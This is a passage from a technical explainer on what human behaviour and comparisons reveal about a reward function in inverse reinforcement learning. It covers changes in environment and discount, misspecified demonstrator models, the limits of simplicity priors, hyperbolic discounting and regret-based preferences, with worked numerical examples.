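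When the environment changes, a learned reward could have any expected value at the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities change. Skalse and colleagues prove this for any two environments with transition probabilities τ₁ and τ₂. For any true reward function R₁ and any choice of target numbers L(s, a), some S′-redistribution of R₁ under τ₁ has an expected reward of exactly L(s, a) under τ₂ at every state-action pair where τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

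To prove it, take one such pair and treat the new reward for each next state s′ as an unknown x(s′). The average of x under τ₁ must equal the average of R₁ under τ₁, so that the data stay the same, and the average of x under τ₂ must equal L(s, a). These two linear equations can have no solution only if their coefficients are proportional. The coefficients are the transition probabilities under τ₁ and under τ₂. Each set sums to 1, so they are proportional only if they are identical. We assumed that they differ, so a solution exists. For pairs with the same probabilities in both environments, we keep R₁.

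In the example, the equations are

0.5x(h) + 0.5x(l) = 5 and 0.9x(h) + 0.1x(l) = L,

which give x(h) = (L − 1)/0.8 and x(l) = 10 − x(h). Setting L = 1 gives the learned reward above. To make "risky" worth 100, we would need a reward of about 124 for h and −114 for l.

The theorem applies to every data source that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged. These include Q-values, anything computable from them, and optimal, Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators. The theorem doesn't apply to exact returns or Boltzmann comparisons of trajectories, because they show directly that h is worth more than l.

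A learned reward can fail even when the environments differ only slightly. If "risky" reached h with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, rewards of −195 for h and 205 for l would fit the old data but make "risky" worth only 1 in the new environment. Skalse proves that after a small change in the transition probabilities of a single state, some reward functions that fit the same data rank the new environment's policies in opposite orders, or as close to opposite as we like.

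However, these failures after small changes happen only when rewards are enormous. If the learner knows that every reward lies between 0 and 10, the learned value of "risky" at probability 0.51 must be between 4.9 and 5.1, and "risky" is still the best action. In general, if all rewards lie in a range of width W, the error in an action's expected reward is at most W times the sum of the absolute changes in its transition probabilities. Skalse's theorem therefore means that the data alone can't rule out failure when a simulator differs slightly from reality, though not every small difference is dangerous. The learner also needs some limit on the size of the rewards.

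A limit of this kind doesn't help when the change is large. Skalse gives the example of an agent on a slippery grid that wraps around at the edges. When the agent tries to move right, it goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function could give 1 for any of these three moves. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both functions reverse the signs for moves to the left and give 0 for moving straight up or down, they have the same expected rewards everywhere on the slippery grid. On a grid where the agent always moves as intended, the first function rewards it for going right and the second for going left.

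### If the reward ignores the next state

Suppose the true reward depends only on the state and action, and the learner knows this. No two such reward functions differ by S′-redistribution, so the theorem no longer applies. But potential shaping is still a problem. As we saw earlier, a demonstrator's policy cannot distinguish r(s, a) from

r(s, a) + γE₁[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s),

where E₁ is the expectation under the training environment's transition probabilities. For this change to be harmless in a new environment, the expectation would have to use the new probabilities. Since it uses the old ones, the value of each action shifts by γ(E₁[Φ(S′)] − E₂[Φ(S′)]), where E₂ is the expectation in the new environment.

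We can see this in the version of the example where the agent receives the rewards for h, l, m and w when it leaves those states. Rewards of 0 for leaving h and 10/γ for leaving l fit the old demonstrations just as well as the true rewards, which are 10/γ for leaving h and 0 for leaving l. When "risky" starts to reach h with probability 0.9, its learned value is 1 and its true value is 9, as in the earlier version.

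The learned values are less arbitrary than before, though, because a potential has one number per state, while the theorem allowed a separate choice for every state-action pair. The true reward must also depend only on the state and action. If it depends on whether the agent reaches h or l, a learner that assigns a fixed value of 5 to "risky" will still be wrong when the odds change.

### When the discount changes

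Potential shaping also depends on the discount. In the version of the example where w leads to a terminal state, suppose the reward is 1 for reaching w and 0 for leaving it, and the demonstrator's discount is 0.9. Shaping with Φ(w) = 500 adds 450 to the first reward and subtracts 500 from the second. "Wait" still has a value of 451 − 0.9 × 500 = 1, so the demonstrations are unchanged. An agent with a discount of 0.89 would value "wait" at 451 − 0.89 × 500 = 6 and prefer it to "risky", which has a value of 5.

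Skalse proves that this can happen for any two different discounts, as long as the agent's actions can affect where it goes next. If they can't, the agent never has to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later, so the discount doesn't matter.

The two kinds of change affect different sources. The table shows which sources still determine the policy order after each change, assuming the new environment makes no new transitions possible or reachable.

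| Source | New transition probabilities | New discount |
|---|---|---|
| Returns or Boltzmann comparisons of fragments | yes | yes |
| Returns or Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories | yes | no |
| Preferences between lotteries over trajectories | yes | no |
| Q-values | no | yes |
| Advantages | no | no |
| Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | no | no |

All of these sources rank policies correctly in a fixed environment, but comparisons of trajectories are clearly better than demonstrations if the agent will work in a different environment. None of the sources reveals the rewards for transitions that never occurred in training. If "risky" sometimes led to m in the new environment, the agent would need one of the 59 rewards the learner has no data on.

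### Which rewards agree in every environment?

We could require a reward function to rank policies correctly under any transition probabilities. Potential shaping and positive scaling preserve the ranking in every case, because neither depends on those probabilities. Skalse shows that they are the only changes to the reward that preserve preferences between all probability distributions over trajectories from a given state, including trajectories that the environment could never produce.

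Other changes besides shaping and scaling can also preserve the policy order in every environment, as a counterexample from Skalse shows. In our example, suppose "risky" earns 1 for reaching h and 0.5 for reaching l, and every other transition earns 0. A second reward function swaps the 1 and the 0.5. If "risky" can lead to h or l, its expected reward is positive under both functions, so both rank policies by how often they take "risky", with earlier steps counting more. If it can't, every policy earns 0 under both. The two functions therefore order policies the same way whatever the transition probabilities are, even though no combination of shaping and scaling turns one into the other.

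The swap works because only one state-action pair gives any reward. In each environment, the two functions differ by S′-redistribution and scaling, but the scaling factor depends on the environment. Comparing policies cannot reveal the difference, because a policy controls only how often the agent takes "risky", not what happens afterwards. Nobody has yet found the exact conditions under which two reward functions rank policies the same way for all transition probabilities.

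Skalse has also conjectured that two reward functions have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when they have the same policy order in every environment. The conjecture excludes reward functions whose optimal policies don't depend on the transition probabilities. A reader objected that two reward functions could agree about every action that is ever optimal but disagree about two actions that are never optimal.

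A small example with two states and γ = 0.1 confirms the objection. In the first state, the first reward function gives a reward of 10 for action a, 1 for b and 0 for c. The second reward function swaps the rewards for b and c. In the second state, every action gives 0 under both functions. No return can exceed 10/(1 − 0.1), or about 11.1, so choosing b or c in the first state returns at most 1 + 0.1 × 11.1, or about 2.1. Action a gives 10 immediately, so it is always the best action there. In the second state, the best action is the one most likely to lead to the first state. Which action that is depends on the transition probabilities, so the exception doesn't apply, but it is the same action under both reward functions.

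The two functions therefore have the same optimal policies in every environment, but not always the same policy order. If the agent always stays in the first state, always taking b is better than always taking c under one function and worse under the other. The same example works for any γ below 0.9, and the low discount only makes the arithmetic easier. The conjecture is false as stated, but a version that ignores actions that can never be optimal might still be true.

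### Learning from several environments

A change of environment can also help identify the true reward. If the learner observes the same person in two environments, it can rule out reward functions that fit the data from only one of them.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with known β acts in the four-outcome example twice, first when "risky" reaches h half the time and then when it does so with probability 0.9. The first policy shows that "risky" is worth 4 more than "wait", and the second that it is worth 8 more. Writing h, l and w for the rewards of reaching those states, this gives

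0.5h + 0.5l − w = 4 and 0.9h + 0.1l − w = 8.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.4(h − l) = 4, so h is 10 more than l. The learner now knows that h = w + 9 and l = w − 1, and m = w + 3 follows from either policy, so only the shared constant w remains unknown.

Even an optimal demonstrator reveals more if we can vary the environment. If we lower the chance that "risky" leads to h, the demonstrator switches to "safe" once that chance drops below 40%. The switch shows that m lies 40% of the way from l to h. A person's choices between gambles provide the same information, but here the learner gets it by watching instead of asking.

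Researchers have taken two approaches to removing ambiguity in this way. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) reports that Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied rewards that depend only on the state, which can make the reward identifiable up to a constant. Skalse and colleagues cite the same work as showing that behaviour in several tasks leaves less ambiguity than behaviour in one. Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) let the reward depend on the action as well, and gave conditions on pairs of environments.

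For MCE demonstrators, the condition follows from the shaping formula. A rival reward fits both environments if it differs from the true reward by some δ(s, a) that counts as shaping in each of them, which means

δ(s, a) = γE₁[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s) = γE₂[Ψ(S′)] − Ψ(s)

for some potentials Φ and Ψ. The two environments together determine the reward up to a constant exactly when every δ of this form is constant.

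Rolland and colleagues' version is easy to check by computer. Each of the two environments has a matrix with a row for every state-action pair and a column for every state. The column for a state lists how the reward changes if the potential is 1 at that state and 0 everywhere else. Placing the two matrices side by side gives one matrix with 2|S| columns. A constant potential has the same effect in both environments, so at least one column is redundant and the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank equals 2|S| − 1.

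Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2023 that knowing the reward up to a constant is necessary and sufficient for the learned reward to produce the demonstrator's policy exactly after any small change to the transition probabilities. Not knowing the constant is harmless only when the agent can't influence how long the task lasts. If the new environment has an exit, the agent could still behave like the robot that never leaves the building.

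A learner generally needs more than two environments to recover a reward that depends on the next state. Each environment gives one equation for each state-action pair, but the reward has one unknown for each next state the action can lead to. Two environments are enough for "risky" because it has only two outcomes. With five outcomes, the learner would normally need five environments.

### Learning from several discounts

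The equation for δ also covers a demonstrator who acts in the same environment under two discounts, γ₁ and γ₂. We replace γ with γ₁ in the first expression and γ₂ in the second, and use the same transition probabilities in both. Rearranging gives

Φ(s) − Ψ(s) = E[γ₁Φ(S′) − γ₂Ψ(S′)]

for every action in s. The function inside the expectation therefore has the same expected next value for all actions. Suppose that only constant functions have this property in every state. Then γ₁Φ − γ₂Ψ is some constant c, and the equation says that Φ − Ψ equals c as well. With γ₁ ≠ γ₂, both can hold only if Φ and Ψ are themselves constant, so δ is too. If some non-constant function does have the property, we can work backwards from it to build a non-constant δ, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

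In the version of the example where the agent leaves w for a terminal state, the learner can detect shaping at w by observing behaviour at a second discount. With Φ(w) = 5, the shaped rewards are 5.5 and −5. Their total discounted value is 1 at a discount of 0.9 but 3 at a discount of 0.5, while the true rewards are worth 1 at both. The learner can therefore rule out the shaped reward if the demonstrator's behaviour at 0.5 shows that "wait" is still worth 1. But the learner can't distinguish h from l this way, because the agent reaches both at the same time.

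An experimenter usually can't set a human demonstrator's discount directly. But adding a known chance that the task ends after each step has the same effect as lowering the discount, if the demonstrator takes that chance into account.

### How different do the environments need to be?

Environments with different transition probabilities can provide exactly the same information about a reward. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms with γ = 0.5. In one environment, it remains in its current room with probability 0.9 if it chooses "stay" and 0.3 if it chooses "switch". In another, these probabilities are 1 and 0.5. Whatever reward a demonstrator has for each state and action, they behave identically in both environments, whether they are optimal, Boltzmann-rational or MCE, so watching them in the second environment as well reveals nothing more about their reward.

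*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) shows that two sets of transition probabilities give the same optimal actions for every reward on states and actions exactly when a single invertible matrix, with rows that each add up to 1, converts the values of every policy in one environment into its values in the other, whatever the reward. An environment with n states and m actions per state has mn(n − 1) free transition probabilities. If all the probabilities are positive, they can be changed in n(n − 1) independent directions without altering any optimal action. A second environment is therefore less likely to be redundant when the agent has many actions. Redundancy is also rare if rewards may depend on the next state, because almost any change to the transition probabilities then alters the optimal actions for some reward.

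A second environment can pass the rank test and still be almost useless. In the four-outcome example, the two environments show how much the value of "risky" changes when the chance of reaching h changes. If that chance rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the value changes by 0.4(h − l), and an error of 0.1 in measuring the change gives an error of 0.25 in h − l. If the chance rises only to 0.51, the value changes by 0.01(h − l), and the same measurement error gives an error of 10 in h − l, which is as large as the true difference.

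Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this can reverse the learned reward. In their example, an MCE demonstrator earns 1 for every step in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first training environment, actions have no effect. In the second, one action in state 0 makes staying there very slightly more likely. The two environments together pass the rank test, but the demonstrator's choices are so close to random in both that they also nearly fit the opposite reward, which gives −1 for every step in state 1.

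In the new environment, state 0 always leads to state 1, and in state 1 the agent chooses whether to stay. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the demonstrator would leave state 1 on about 34% of steps, while an agent trained on the reversed reward would leave on about 64%.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with the second principal angle between two subspaces of reward functions. Each subspace consists of the shaping changes that one of the two environments can't detect. Both contain the constants, so the second principal angle is the smallest angle between them once the constants are set aside. When it is large, two rough estimates of the reward, one from each environment, overlap only near the truth. The learned reward could be far from the truth if the angle is small, because the estimates then overlap there too.

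They prove that if both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, an agent trained on it in any new environment is within a constant times ε̂/sin²(θ/2) of optimal under the true reward, where θ is this angle. The constant can be very large, because it grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) for the usual entropy bonus and increases as the demonstrator becomes less random. The bound shows what makes transfer easier or harder, but it is too loose for a developer to use in deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

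In an experiment on a windy grid, two simulated demonstrators pursued the same reward, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. The researchers then trained agents on the learned reward in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind, where the effects of the actions were shuffled. As expected, the learned rewards transferred better when stronger winds made the two training environments more different.

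The same paper proves a more reassuring result for a single demonstrator. If the reward depends on the state and action and is bounded, it transfers approximately to environments close enough to the training environment. This agrees with the bounded version of the four-outcome example, where a shift from 0.5 to 0.51 did little harm.

Developers who can choose the training environments can learn more about the reward by picking ones that reveal different parts of it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing them. The method suits a robotics lab that can easily change the friction or weight of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The learner first collects demonstrations in every available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses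 the environment where the demonstrator's behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

The method's worst loss across the available environments provably falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, however many environments there are. The guarantee extends to environments outside the set, except for an error caused by parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. No amount of data can remove this error. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

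The proof assumes an MCE demonstrator with known β and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions. It relies heavily on the second assumption, which means the learner only has to find the weights. If the true reward depends on something the features leave out, such as whether "risky" ended in h or l, the learner may choose its environments well and still learn a reward that fails in the next environment.

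## What happens when people do not behave as the model assumes?

Every result so far assumes that the learner has a correct model of how people turn their reward function into data. In practice, learners use simple models, such as Boltzmann rationality, and Skalse points out that human data differs observably from the data these models generate. A learner with the wrong model can fit unlimited data perfectly and still return the wrong reward function.

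Suppose people with the true reward function R produce the data g(R), but the learner assumes that the data is f(R). The learner then looks for a reward function R′ with f(R′) = g(R). Whether the wrong assumption does harm depends on how R′ differs from R.

### When is a wrong model good enough?

Skalse and Abate define robustness relative to a standard of sameness, such as having the same policy order or the same optimal policies. Call two reward functions equivalent if they are the same by the chosen standard. Then f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

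- If f(R′) = g(R), then R′ is equivalent to R. Whatever the learner returns is therefore good enough, even though its model is wrong.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ is equivalent to R₂. The model must be good enough when it is correct. Skalse and Abate include this to exclude uninteresting edge cases, in which f is too ambiguous but only on data that g never produces.
- Every output of g is also a possible output of f. Otherwise the learner could receive data that are impossible according to its model, and what it did next would depend on the algorithm.
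- f and g are different functions. If they were the same, there would be no misspecification.

These conditions imply that, for every R, the data g(R) must equal f(R′) for some R′ equivalent to R. So f tolerates exactly those people who behave as f predicts for a reward function equivalent to their own.

A model therefore tolerates mistakes only if it reveals more about the reward than the use requires. Suppose f reveals no more than that, so it produces the same data for R and R′ whenever they are equivalent. Then f(R′) = f(R), so g(R) = f(R) for every R, and g is the same function as f.

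Summarising the data does not make a model robust to wrong assumptions about behaviour. Suppose the assumed model f is not robust to the actual behaviour g, and g only produces data that f could also produce. Then, for any function h that summarises the data, f followed by h is not robust to g followed by h.

### Which errors do the demonstrator models tolerate?

Skalse and Abate apply the definition to the three standard models of a demonstrator.

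| Model the learner assumes | Errors it tolerates if the policy order must be right | Errors it tolerates if the optimal policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | a wrong β | any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often |
| MCE | a wrong β | some, but with no simple description |
| Optimal, taking every optimal action | none, as the order is unknown even without errors | none |

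The Boltzmann result for the policy order holds because reward transformations that preserve this order can change the optimal advantages only by multiplying them all by a positive constant c. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a reward function transformed in this way therefore behaves like one with the original reward function and βc in place of β. The same reasoning applies to an MCE demonstrator, because scaling the reward is equivalent to changing the weight on entropy.

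β can even depend on the reward function, so a demonstrator may be more careful when the whole task matters more. But it must be the same in every state. Take the version of the four-outcome example with two equally likely start states, and suppose the demonstrator has β = 1 at one and, being tired, β = 0.5 at the other. A learner that assumes β = 1 everywhere infers that taking "safe" instead of "risky" costs 1 at the first start and 0.5 at the second. A policy that plays safe only at the first start is truly as good as one that plays safe only at the second, but the learned reward ranks the second policy higher.

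The learner still gets the optimal policy right here, since "risky" remains the most frequent action at both starts. It also gets the optimal policy right when the demonstrator is epsilon-greedy, but it gets the policy order wrong. With ε = 0.1, the demonstrator takes "risky" 28 times as often as either of the other actions, so a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 concludes that "safe" and "wait" are both 3.33 worse than "risky", when the true gaps are 1 and 4.

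If the learner had assumed an optimal demonstrator instead, it would have concluded that all three actions were equally good, because the demonstrator sometimes takes each of them. The optimality model has no tolerance for deviations because the reward functions it leaves ambiguous are exactly those that count as equivalent under the standard. Each set of observed actions corresponds to one class of reward functions, those for which exactly these actions are optimal, so any deviation from the model puts the learner in the wrong class.

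This verdict of failure is strict because it applies even when a demonstrator always takes the same one of two equally good actions, which does no harm to an agent trained on the learned reward.

Confusing the two noisy models can lead a learner to rank two decisions in the wrong order. In the earlier example, all three actions after decision A earn 1, while after decision B one action earns 1 and the others are disastrous. Suppose choosing B also earns an immediate bonus of 0.5, which makes it the better choice. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, an MCE demonstrator still chooses A about 1.6 times as often as B, because random choices there lose no reward. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore concludes that A is better by 0.49. Likewise, if the bonus were on A and the demonstrator were Boltzmann-rational, a learner that assumed the MCE model would conclude that B was better by 0.49.

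The theorem does not cover an optimal demonstrator, because they never take "safe" and the Boltzmann model gives every action a positive probability. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat the missing actions as very rare, in which case the learned reward still makes the right actions optimal.

### A wrong discount or wrong dynamics

The learner's model also includes the environment and the discount, and Skalse and Abate prove that errors in either are worse than a wrong β. If the data are insensitive to S′-redistribution, a learner with the wrong transition probabilities may not even get the optimal policies right. The same is true of a learner with the wrong discount if the data are insensitive to potential shaping and the agent's actions can affect where it goes next. Data from all three demonstrator models are insensitive to both S′-redistribution and potential shaping.

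Suppose the learner believes that "risky" leads to h with probability 0.6 and otherwise to l, when the true probability of h is 0.5. The demonstrator's behaviour shows that "risky" is worth 1 more than "safe" and 4 more than "wait". Rewards of 25 for h, −25 for l, 4 for m and 1 for w fit these differences exactly under the learner's probabilities, because "risky" is then worth 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 25 = 5, while "safe" is worth 4 and "wait" is worth 1. In the real environment, the same rewards make "risky" worth 0, so an agent trained on them there would choose "safe".

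For the discount, the proof shapes the reward at a single state with a potential of X. If the learner assumes γ₁ and the true discount is γ₂, this changes a policy's expected return by

X · n · (γ₁ − γ₂),

plus a constant that is the same for all policies. Here n is the expected discounted number of times the policy enters that state. When γ₁ = γ₂, the change disappears. Otherwise, a large enough X of the right sign makes it worthwhile to enter the state as often, or as rarely, as possible.

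These errors matter only if the agent plans with a different discount or different dynamics from the learner's. An agent that also assumed "risky" led to h with probability 0.6 would value it at 5 and take it. In general, a Boltzmann learner chooses a reward function whose optimal advantages, computed with the learner's discount and dynamics, match the demonstrator's. An agent that plans with the same wrong discount and dynamics will therefore favour the demonstrator's most frequent actions, which are the optimal ones. The errors start to matter when someone corrects the simulator or moves the agent to the real world.

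Skalse and Abate found the result for discounts surprising, since researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and it can be hard to tell which discount a demonstrator used. But their theorem requires the optimal policies to be exactly right, and they presume that a nearly correct discount would give similar policies. To test that, we need a distance between reward functions, which the next section introduces.

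Knowing more about the reward can also remove the problem of a wrong discount. If only one transition has a non-zero reward, for example, the discount does not affect which policies are optimal. A learner that looks for rewards of this kind is therefore not misled by a wrong discount, as long as the true reward is one of them.

### Can the learner work out how people plan?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough to learn the model and the reward together, even if the learner prefers simple explanations. Learning both would otherwise seem a natural way to avoid relying on a fixed model that may be wrong.

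We can describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is their reward function and p is their planner. A planner is a function that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. The pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner returns π for every reward function.

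Observing the person in more environments doesn't help identify their reward function, because a planner can specify any response to each one. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations would add no information.

The potential harm is large. Suppose the learner cannot tell whether the true reward in the four-outcome example is R or −R. Under R, the best return is 5, so a policy with an expected return of v has a loss of 5 − v. Under −R, the best action is "wait", which returns −1, so the same policy has a loss of v − 1. The two losses add up to 4, which is the largest possible loss, so at least one of them is 2 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that for any policy, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

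Scientists face similar problems all the time, because infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. They then construct three pairs that are compatible with any policy π:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere
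- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes in each state and 0 for any other action
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other action.

Applying the planner to the reward is a short step that produces π from any compatible pair, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each of the three pairs above needs only π and a few extra instructions, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. But none is a sensible account of a person. In the first, the person wants nothing. In the second, they want to do exactly what they do, and in the third, they aim for the opposite of what they want and always achieve it.

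A sensible pair of planner and reward also has an opposite of nearly the same complexity. If the person's true planner is p and their true reward is R, the planner −p reverses the sign of any reward and then applies p. The pair (−p, −R) reverses the sign twice, so it predicts the same behaviour as (p, R), even though its reward is the opposite of what the person wants.

A preference for simplicity misleads the learner only if the sensible pair is also noticeably more complex than the three degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is, and they give three arguments. First, a sensible pair implies a lot of detailed information about how far each decision falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to quantify this bias and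 explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. Third, philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to find a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour.

Critics reply that these arguments show only that the sensible pair is complex, and human behaviour is complex too. If people have goals and plan to achieve them, the shortest program for their behaviour might work by simulating those goals and plans. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because they need the same program plus a few instructions. The proof does not rule this out. But the shortest program for human behaviour may also contain no separate part recognisable as a reward function.

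Critics also object that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics, where it seems to work well. A physicist could explain every event in history by an empty initial state and a "law" that lists all the events. One answer is that all these explanations predict the same events, so someone who only wants predictions loses little by choosing the wrong one. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly says that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, not just to predict what people will do. But physicists also want to know what would have happened under different conditions, and for that they need the right division into laws and initial conditions, so the analogy doesn't settle the matter.

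Opposite pairs are harder to dismiss. If reversing the signs takes ten extra bits, a standard simplicity prior makes the opposite pair about a thousand times less likely than the sensible one. No observation can change that ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. The number of bits also depends on the programming language, and in some languages the opposite pair is shorter.

Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the first degenerate pair is still among the simplest when a program's running time is counted as well as its length, and that the other two are too if the planner can read the reward function's source code. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a learner could still use one degenerate pair in half of the states and another in the rest.

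Evidence about a person's internal reasoning might help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want to win money and think, based on her cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think his hand is better because he seems confident. She acts the same way in both cases. If she were a computer program, we could see which calculation she performed, but only if we knew what the program's variables stood for.

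Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which it cannot derive from observation. The standard demonstrator models are assumptions of this kind. For instance, the Boltzmann model takes β to be positive, which rules out a person who systematically chooses what they like least. Without such assumptions, behaviour does not determine the reward, the policy order, or even the optimal policies.

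However, a learner can assume less than a complete model of how people behave. Skalse describes a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, which ran into significant practical difficulties. In principle, a learner could watch someone play a game with known scoring, infer how they plan, and use that to interpret their other behaviour. It would have to assume that they plan the same way when pursuing their own goals. Skalse also cites Chan and colleagues (2021), who experimented with many models of human bias. They found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that making the model closer to people's actual behaviour reduces those errors.

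### People who change their minds as time passes

Almost all work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, the γᵗ weighting used so far. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what such a person's behaviour reveals about their reward function.

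In one example, someone can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for 0. At the gym they can exercise, for −16, or go home, for 0. If they exercise, they then enjoy the benefits, for 30. With k = 1, the three successive weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. But once they are at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather leave.

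Only exponential discounting avoids such reversals in general. With any other kind, "optimal" can mean several things, so Skalse and Abate define three types of agent. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A naïve agent always follows the plan that currently looks best, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't exercise and never buys the membership. With exponential discounting, all three definitions are equivalent to ordinary optimality.

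Each type of agent has a Boltzmann version, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value. For naïve and sophisticated agents, behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping, in which the appropriate Q-values in each state all fall by the same amount. Unlike ordinary shaping, this has no simple formula, but the new reward can be computed by working backwards from the end of the task. The exact ambiguity for resolute agents is an open question, because their behaviour in a state can depend on when they reach it.

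A naïve agent with β = 1 in the gym example buys the membership 73% of the time and, once at the gym, exercises 27% of the time. But suppose its rewards were 1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for everything else. Buying would still be worth 1 more than going home, and exercising would still be worth 1 less than not exercising, so the agent would behave the same way. The data are therefore consistent with both someone who wants to be fit but puts off exercising and someone who likes buying memberships and gains nothing from exercise.

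An agent that discounts exponentially would behave differently under the two reward functions. With γ = 0.9, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9 under the first, so this is the best plan. Under the second, the best plan is to buy the membership and go home. Even a learner that knows exactly how the person discounts can't tell which reward function is right.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is widespread. In nearly every environment where all episodes end within a fixed number of steps, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. This holds unless the person's weight for a reward one step away, which is 1/2 in the gym example, equals γ. Even then, some environments still have such pairs if the later weights differ from exponential ones.

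The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who discounts exponentially determines the whole policy order. If the demonstrator discounts hyperbolically, their behaviour no longer determines even which policies are optimal for an agent that discounts exponentially. It still determines how the demonstrator would behave in the same environment.

A learner that wrongly assumes exponential discounting does worse in this example. In its data, the person leaves the gym more often than they exercise, and every reward function that fits under its model makes leaving the best action. Whether that is a mistake depends on which of the person's preferences count. They would have disagreed that leaving was best when buying the membership but agreed at the gym, and we cannot determine from their behaviour which preference an assistant should serve.

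### People who judge decisions instead of rewards

Standard models of comparisons assume that people prefer the clip with the higher return, but people may instead prefer the clip that shows better decisions. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (Knox et al., 2022) proposes that people compare clips by regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of optimal. In the notation used here, the regret of a step is −A⋆(s, a), and the regret of a clip is the discounted sum over its steps.

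Suppose one clip in the four-outcome example shows "risky" leading to l, and another shows "safe" leading to m. The returns are 0 and 4, so someone who judges by return prefers the second clip. But taking "risky" was the right decision, even though it turned out badly. The regrets are therefore 0 and 1, and someone who judges by regret prefers the first clip.

Suppose that people make Boltzmann comparisons of fragments by regret, but the learner assumes they are comparing returns. It treats the advantages as rewards and infers that h and l are both worth 0, m is worth −1 and w is worth −4. All four values are wrong, but they give the three actions expected rewards of 0, −1 and −4, each 5 below the true one, so the policy order is still right.

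This holds in any environment. The optimal advantage is

A⋆(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV⋆(S′)] − V⋆(s),

which is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V⋆ and an S′-redistribution. Someone who judges by regret therefore makes the same choices as someone who judges by return but has an equivalent reward function. By Skalse and Abate's criterion, the return model is robust to this error if the policy order is all that matters.

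Because of the error, the learner can't recover the full reward, which Boltzmann comparisons of fragments would otherwise determine on every possible transition. It also can't transfer the learned reward to an environment with different transition probabilities. If "risky" started to lead to h only 10% of the time, its true value would fall to 1, but the learned reward would still rank it first.

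Knox and colleagues later studied this confusion directly in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) and found that it is not particularly harmful as long as the developer avoids one specific pitfall. Some care is needed because comparisons of equally long clips still leave a constant unknown, like the one that kept the robot from leaving the building.

If people never make mistakes, judging by regret helps the learner. Error-free comparisons of returns don't always determine the optimal policies, as the example with a reward of 7 for h showed. Under the regret model, every optimal step ties with the empty fragment and every suboptimal step loses to it, so the comparisons show which actions are optimal in every state. Even a learner that wrongly assumes people are comparing returns finds the optimal policies, because it gives optimal steps a reward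 of zero and all other steps a negative reward.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited preferences based on regret identify a reward function equivalent to the true one, and that preferences based on return fail to do so in several settings. They also found that the regret model predicted real people's choices better than the return model and produced policies that better matched people's interests. However, people can judge by regret only if they know what the best action would have been, which may be unrealistic in tasks they find hard.

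### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

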